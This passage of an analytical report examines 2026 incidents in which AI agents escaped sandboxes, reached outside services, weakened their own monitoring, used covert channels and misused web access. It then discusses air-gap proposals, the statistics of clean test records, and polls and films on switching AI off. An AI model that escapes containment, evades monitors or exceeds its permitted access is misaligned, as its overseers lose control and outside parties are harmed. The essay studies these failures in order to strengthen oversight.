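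The earliest of these runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. Lampson worried about leaks that go unnoticed like this. Here the company running the test also missed them for about three months, although the evidence was in its own logs.

Similar reports followed from other developers. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had breached an outside company because of a comparable testing error, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past a sandbox's limits and copied test answers from the internet. Anthropic disclosed another cybersecurity incident on September 9.

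### Training on a saved copy of the web

After July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. It built them an offline environment where they could still learn to search, browse and use applications. On September 20, a research model got out of that environment through a misconfiguration and sent questions to a public chatbot.

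This event was much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI noticed it much faster. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer began examining it three minutes later. But the model kept working for almost two and a half hours before somebody stopped it. In August OpenAI had told its staff to pause any activity that triggered a severe alert if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the stop seems to have come about two hours late.

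OpenAI then paused all training of its most advanced models until October 1. Its statement of October 23, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says it used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own environments. The agents found no route to the internet that a model could easily use while hiding from the monitors, but they did find previously unknown flaws in the barriers and ways for separately confined agents to communicate. This doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to use or one that the monitors would notice. The agents were communicating through covert channels, which Lampson doubted anyone could fully list.

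Anthropic had announced its own restrictions two weeks earlier, on October 9. Its wider review had found models misusing web access it had deliberately given them. One model ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error. Others accessed paywalled data, and one sent the police a tip containing invented information, which their system marked as spam. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic restricted live access across its internal evaluations until it could show its safeguards were reliable. The company stopped some public tests and moved others offline.

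Anthropic also tested new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour against the reported cases, and the tools blocked every one. The company already knew about those cases, so this is the least we should expect, and it matters more how well the tools block tricks that no one has anticipated.

OpenAI intends its rule to last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, but it hasn't described those safeguards. The company believes that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, which is plausible for reading and searching. But a saved copy of a shop's website can't process a purchase, so developers have to simulate what happens after an agent clicks "buy", and the agent may learn habits that work better in the simulation than in the real shop.

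The new rule treats the agent as a possible attacker. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's aim of a boundary that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This is a higher standard than for ordinary sandboxes, which mainly have to cope with faulty programs and human intruders. By then OpenAI had a further reason for caution, because in early October two of its agents doing routine programming work had weakened their own monitoring after treating ordinary instructions as permission.

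### The letter and the cost of an air gap

About a month after six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, scientists published an open letter asking developers to go further. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported over 200 signatories, and the number later reached 499, according to InfoCom. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI.

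The signatories recommend that anyone developing, deploying or testing models capable of cyberattacks "initially default to air gapping" them, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They also want an international body to set standards for safer kinds of connection, and companies to report containment failures to it for later publication. The connection standards matter because products that people use over the internet can't stay air-gapped permanently.

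The first proposal's requirements aren't entirely clear. NDTV's report describes models physically cut off from the internet, while dpa-AFX defines an air gap as physical or logical isolation. OpenAI's researchers still direct their experiments remotely, so the company's offline environment has no physical gap, though it might count as logically isolated. A company could therefore claim to comply already if logical isolation is enough, but would have to rebuild much of how it works if the gap must be physical.

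Part of the argument for disconnection is that the failures were avoidable. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of them "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, didn't sign the letter but gives a similar explanation. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*, in The News International, reports that he attributes the incidents to engineering failures rather than to any existential danger from AI. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the existing EU AI Act is enough.

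Whether isolation would have prevented an incident depends on its cause and on the kind of isolation.

| Event | General cause | Would correct settings have prevented it? | Would an air gap have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet at Natanz | People carried the program in | No | No, the plant had one |
| OpenAI, July | Flaws in a permitted service | Only in part | Yes for Hugging Face, but not for OpenAI's own systems |
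| Anthropic, reported July 30 | Machines online by mistake | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Misconfiguration | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, reported October 9 | Misuse of permitted web access | No | Yes, but these tests used the live web on purpose |

The signatories are right about Anthropic's three breaches and OpenAI's September incident, which a proper check of the connection would have prevented. OpenAI's July incident is harder to call a lapse, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents found previously unknown flaws. A physical gap would still have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but not out of OpenAI's own research computers, where they gained administrator access to a cluster.

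The main objection to isolation is the practical burden on developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would in practice require moving research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, tired of online commenters telling him to just disconnect the models, explained that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

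Those thousands of researchers would make isolation less safe as well as less convenient. Each would need a way to get code in and results out, and Natanz suggests that a gap can be breached when many people carry things across it. A gap around a finished model used by a few analysts would be much easier to maintain than one around a busy research program.

The measures companies have taken so far were already expensive, though they fall well short of a physical gap. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its training environments. Nobody seems to have published a figure for what a full air gap would add. Adler's worry about acting alone is perhaps less pressing now that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced restrictions within two weeks of each other, but a competitor that kept its models online would still save the money.

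An offline environment is a reasonable compromise for training, because researchers can keep working from their desks while the models see only saved pages. But it depends on software, which has flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will probably take years, and that AI capabilities will advance faster than that. If so, the case for a physical gap is strongest for short tests of dangerous skills, where the few people who need access would only have to spend a week at the data center in Iowa.

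Isolating each agent also isn't enough if the agents share a service, as Green argues in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared place. Green thinks personal assistants that read each other's emails and shared documents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs", a worm being a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. An assistant that answers email can't be air-gapped, because it has to be connected to a network to do its job.

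### What a clean record proves

A developer who has fixed the known faults will want to know how much comfort to take from a period without failures. Turchin's formula for getting through n independent uses safely, (1 − p)^n, also applies to test runs, with p as the chance that a run fails. Setting it to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

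p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A company that then did 100,000 runs at that rate would expect 300 failures. The actual rate could also be much lower, since a perfect container would produce the same record.

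Anthropic's review found six failures in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team that checked 10,000 independent runs would have about a 65% chance of finding no failures, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

But the runs were not independent. All six failures came from the same misunderstanding about internet access, and four involved the same fictional company. Suppose 10,000 clean runs are spread evenly across 20 environments, and whether an environment is open depends only on its setup. Running the same environment 500 times then provides little more information than running it once. The effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 10,000, and the upper bound on the share of faulty environments is about 14% instead of 0.03%. A shared fault weakens layered barriers for the same reason.

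When agents communicate, their failures become dependent in another way. In July, one agent's discovery was available to every agent that read the board, so failures could go from none to hundreds within days. The earlier weeks without failures were therefore poor evidence of what would follow.

The runs also have to be comparable, and models change. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A hundred thousand clean runs with the earlier models would have shown mostly that those models didn't try to get out. If a developer then does 200 clean runs with the new model, its upper bound should be calculated from those 200 runs alone, which gives 3/200, or 1.5%. Clean runs on easier tasks can mislead in the same way, since OpenAI's agents discussed unsolved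 tasks on the message board much more often than solved ones.

And somebody has to notice a failure for it to spoil the record. If monitors catch only a fraction d of failures, a record with no *detected* failures gives a bound of about

3 / (d × n)

If monitors catch one failure in ten, 10,000 runs without an alert provide only as much evidence of safety as 1,000 thoroughly examined runs with no failures. Anthropic detected none of its six failures from April until late July, so its clean record over those months was almost no evidence of safety, however many runs it covered.

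Deliberate attacks, such as those OpenAI's agents made on the company's own environments, are better evidence than the same number of ordinary runs because the attackers are looking for faults. But they don't fit the formula well either, since a thousand attempts by the same model may explore much the same ideas, and the next model may have different ones.

A developer can check a physical air gap without counting runs, by having an inspector walk around the building and look for cables and radio equipment. The result holds for any model until somebody changes the wiring. McGurk's teams found an average of 11 connections when they looked.

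## Surveys and case histories on how fiction shaped expectations

There is little evidence that films such as *2001* and the *Terminator* series taught the public what to expect from AI, though writers on AI often assume they did and may be right. Some of the people who told OpenAI to disconnect its models had presumably seen one of these films. Journalists have credited two films with moving American presidents to act, pollsters have asked what people think of AI, and a few researchers have tested whether stories change opinions. None of this work seems to have measured what people believe about erasing an AI's memory or putting it behind an air gap.

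### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years, whether an outsider could get in. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls Ware replying that the military claimed its computers had no contact with the outside world, but that this was "a load of malarkey" because staff left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. The plot therefore depends on a computer that is supposed to be isolated but can be reached from outside. McGurk's teams kept finding the same problem in private companies decades later.

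Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after its release. Lasker, whose parents were old friends of the Reagans, had arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. Four days later, Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and congressmen and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

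The main source for what followed is the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, which MEL Magazine excerpts at length. Reagan's question led to 15 months of memos, working groups and meetings, which ended in NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. Reagan signed it on September 17, 1984.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have learned anything new from the film. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), and he answered quickly, presumably because he already knew. When Ware gave his warnings, no president had wanted an answer. The film led one to ask, which probably brought the directive forward, perhaps by years. It had much less influence on the directive's contents. Latham put the NSA in charge of everyone's computer security because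 he knew what the agency could do. Congress later passed a bill that took this power away, also with no obvious influence from the film.

Several retellings make the story look better supported than it is, because they rely on Kaplan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) cites him, and the Modern War Institute at West Point summarizes a talk he gave. Mark Weinberg, then Reagan's assistant press secretary, is a more independent witness because he was at the screening. He agrees that the film stayed on Reagan's mind but denies that films changed Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. His denial is compatible with Kaplan's account, which concerns computer security.

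Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because Reagan brought up the film himself and asked the question that started the work. It still has to be considered, because the Reagans watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights. Over eight years, some of those films were bound to come shortly before a related policy, and people don't write oral histories about the rest.

Lawmakers also watched clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. This is weaker evidence of influence, since people can show clips to illustrate a view they already hold.

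In *WarGames*, a general makes the same demand as OpenAI's critics, that somebody unplug the computer. An adviser explains that the missile silos would register the shutdown as an attack and launch. But NSDD-145, as Kaplan describes it, was about interception and unauthorized access. Officials took from the film a lesson about people getting into computers, and apparently none about how hard it might be to turn one off. One of the screenwriters' advisers, the hacker David Scott Lewis, credits the film with persuading both the Americans and the Russians to take more of their systems offline. That would be the most direct link between a film and disconnection, but he offers no evidence for it, and he is not neutral, because the writers based much of the hero on him.

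### Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. That day, the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden and said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

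Other outlets made much more of this than Reed had. *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, by the political scientist Drezner, collects the headlines, including one from AV Club that Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after seeing the film. None of the articles added anything about the order beyond what was in the original report. Drezner has written a book that uses zombies to explain international relations, so he is open to the idea that fiction matters. He thinks the anecdote was true but minor, and that the film may have affected Reed more than Biden.

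The timing supports him, since Biden met civil society advocates in San Francisco to discuss AI in June 2023, before the film opened in July. Biden's Cabinet and his council of science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings in the months before the order, and he also questioned technology executives. Reed described Biden as impressed and alarmed by fake images of himself and by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

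Those demonstrations influenced the order. According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to make labelling AI-generated material a priority, and the order required the Commerce Department to issue guidance on it. The other main provisions they describe required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and NIST to write safety standards. The order built on companies' existing voluntary safety commitments and contained nothing resembling a plan to catch the Entity.

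*WarGames* changed more than *Dead Reckoning* did, because Reagan's seeing it started a process that Ware's warnings had failed to start. When Biden saw *Dead Reckoning*, it added one more cause for worry to a process already well under way. *Dead Reckoning* probably influenced the press coverage most. Drezner points out that readers know much more about *Mission: Impossible* than about AI, which makes the film a convenient way to explain an order about test results and watermarks.

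### What pollsters have asked

British researchers began studying how the public pictured AI before chatbots became common. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on AI narratives. The report, based on workshops rather than a poll, raised concerns that humanoid robots and extreme outcomes in fiction could distort public debate.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) reported a nationally representative UK survey in *Scary Robots*. They asked people for their reactions to eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening, and asked them what AI is. Only 42% gave a plausible definition, and 25% thought it meant robots.

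The second figure may matter for containment because a person who pictures a robot will naturally think of a locked room or a switch on its back, and neither does much to contain a file that people can copy. But the survey measured reactions to the stories, so it doesn't show how many people had learned about robots from films, or whether they thought a locked room would work.

Newer polls are more closely related to the subject. The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, published its questions and figures in *AI Toplines* (2026) and interpreted them in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans about generative AI, which produces text or images. Futurism reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the technology's consequences. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) described the views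 of readers of the newspaper the Epoch Times.

| Source | Sample | Statement or subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | 2,519 US adults, October 2025 | Generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do" | 41.5% at least somewhat agreed |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% agreed, 6% disagreed, 9% were not sure |
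| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed, 10% were not sure |
| Futurism | Over 4,400 US adults | AI will have consequences beyond our control | 67% agreed |
| Pointer | Epoch Times readers, May 2026 | Whether humans will keep control of AI | 69% were doubtful |

The readers' poll is weak evidence about anyone except the paper's readers. The other surveys have better samples, but none included a question about whether an AI could be switched off, unplugged or kept offline.

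The off-switch question measures what people want. Someone could agree that companies should guarantee an off switch whether they think turning off an AI is easy or expect it to fight back. The survey also didn't specify what the switch would do. The AI Policy Institute notes that it could mean controlling access to chips, withdrawing the public's access to a model, or cutting the power and network connections at a data center.

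The wording also made it easy to agree. Most of the survey's policy questions offered an alternative or an objection, which could change the result. Support for banning local data centers, for example, fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with them. The off-switch statement offered no alternative and mentioned no drawback, such as a hospital losing a system it depends on. Another statement in the same group, asking Congress to address the risk of losing control, drew 84% agreement. The difference between that and the off-switch statement's 86% is within the survey's 4.2-point margin of error, so much of the support for an off switch may reflect a general wish for control rather than a particular faith in switches.

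Voters under 35 were less keen on the off switch, with 74% in favour. They were also less worried about AI in general, with 41% more concerned than excited about it, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 and over. That may explain their lower support, but films may also have played a part, since these voters were too young to see *WarGames* in a cinema. The survey had no questions about films, so we can't use it to separate these explanations.

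Politicians have expressed the same wish. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from Representative Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Since the sponsors want a law to require that ability, they evidently don't take it for granted.

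The Wisconsin statement measures the belief most relevant to containment. People who think AI can only do what humans tell it to do have little reason to want it contained, except to stop other people from misusing it. The statement is ambiguous, though. People told OpenAI's agents to pass a test, but nobody told them to break into Hugging Face, so a respondent could cite the incident for or against the statement. The survey also took place nine months before the incident, and opinions may have changed since.

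Even if pollsters asked about containment, the answers might not be very informative. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. In the survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, their average score was 48%, while random guessing would average 50%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but the average score was 49%. If people know this little about AI, their answers to a question about air gaps would probably be guesses, which a small change in wording could alter.

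An expectation that appears in films may still be correct. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 51% of the AI specialists surveyed agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Someone who expects an AI to resist being unplugged might have learned this from HAL or from a scientist on the news.

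### Watching and believing

Several studies have found that people who watch more science fiction hold different views on AI and robots from people who watch less. This doesn't show that the films changed their minds, because an interest in technology could explain both what they watch and what they think.

Suppose that half the population is interested in technology. Of that half, 80% watch science fiction and 60% think an AI could escape from a sealed computer. In the other half, the figures are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that the films have no effect at all on this belief. The share of viewers who think an AI could escape is

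0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

and the share of non-viewers is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36

A survey would find an 18-point gap between viewers and non-viewers, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the films. Researchers can adjust for interest in technology if they have measured it well, but not for differences they didn't measure.

The best-known attempt to go further concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision and which campaigners for a ban call killer robots. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that people often claimed science fiction had shaped this debate but had not really tested the claim. Their survey experiment, published in 2018, found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. This finding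 is a correlation, because an experimenter can randomly choose what a questionnaire mentions but not which films people have already seen.

Carpenter also found that support for a campaign did not change when its name used the phrase "killer robots" instead of "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had. That seems right about the phrase, but her result doesn't show whether the *Terminator* films had produced the fear years earlier. For a related study, *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events. She remarked that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data.

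In one laboratory experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. So a single film can have a measurable effect. But the experiment was about what robots are and how people relate to them, and a viewer could learn a lot about that without forming any view on what happens when someone cuts a robot's power.

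A similar experiment on containment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to watch HAL's shutdown, the failed disconnection in *Colossus*, or a nature documentary. A few weeks later, they could ask the volunteers how likely it is that unplugging a dangerous AI would stop it, whether an AI could recover an erased memory, and whether it could affect anything from behind an air gap. Answers given right after the film may only show that people remember the plot.

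Researchers would need to analyse the stories separately, because they show opposite outcomes. Pulling out modules works on HAL, but cutting the link to Colossus leads to a missile strike, and a room full of typists restores the memory of Finch's Machine. Suppose the HAL film raises viewers' confidence in unplugging by 10 points and the Colossus film lowers it by 10. Someone who saw both films would be as confident as before. A survey that measured only how much science fiction people watch would then find no effect, even though each film had a substantial one.

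Even a good experiment would measure only the effect of one more film. People who have never seen *2001* know HAL's red eye from jokes, memes and stock photographs, so the volunteers who watched the documentary would also have been influenced by it. Researchers probably could not find a control group that had not been exposed to the last sixty years of popular culture.

Focus groups hint that real events may bring fiction about AI to mind. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. In July, the messages cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, and many participants dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible. In August, new messages described the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified,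 and they began to mention *2001*, *Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

The August script said that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which encouraged people to name films, so their answers don't prove that films shape how people understand AI. The July result may be more interesting. Participants had presumably known about the Terminator for decades, but this had not persuaded them that AI could get out of control. A report of a real incident seems to have been much more persuasive, and the films then gave participants a way to talk about it. The comparison is rough because the script changed in other ways between the rounds and no control group heard the old version in August.

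### The demand to disconnect

In September 2026, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained that nearly every post they wrote drew five to ten replies asking why the company didn't just disconnect its models, according to InfoCom. The engineer thought the replies showed a gap between public understanding and the conditions in which laboratories train and test their models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had made a similar complaint in July, writing that "very few people understand existing limitations of sandboxing", according to Common Dreams.

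Both may be right, but neither measured anything. People who reply to an OpenAI engineer on social media are not a representative sample of the public, and those who think disconnection would be difficult have less reason to reply. The five to ten replies per post could also come from mostly the same people each time, and some of them were probably joking.

The commenters also may not have got the idea from a film. The first reader to comment on *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), a post about the incident on Schneier's computer security blog, wrote that "Airgapping is a thing" and suspected that OpenAI had configured its sandbox badly. This sounds much more like someone who works with computers than someone remembering HAL. The hundreds of scientists who later signed the open letter on air gaps had professional reasons too. The commenters may have underestimated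 the drawbacks of disconnection, but many experts wanted something similar.

For everybody else, ordinary life explains this expectation more simply than fiction does. People restart frozen laptops by holding down the power button, and they stop a child's video game by switching off the router. These methods nearly always work, and people use them far more often than they watch *2001*. A person who had never seen a film about AI could easily conclude that a misbehaving model should be handled the same way.

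People have also started to learn the opposite lesson from daily life. Many have deleted a photograph from a phone and then found it on a laptop, because both devices were connected to the same online account. That experience prepares people better than HAL's story does to think about copies of a model's weights, because deleting one copy can leave others in place.
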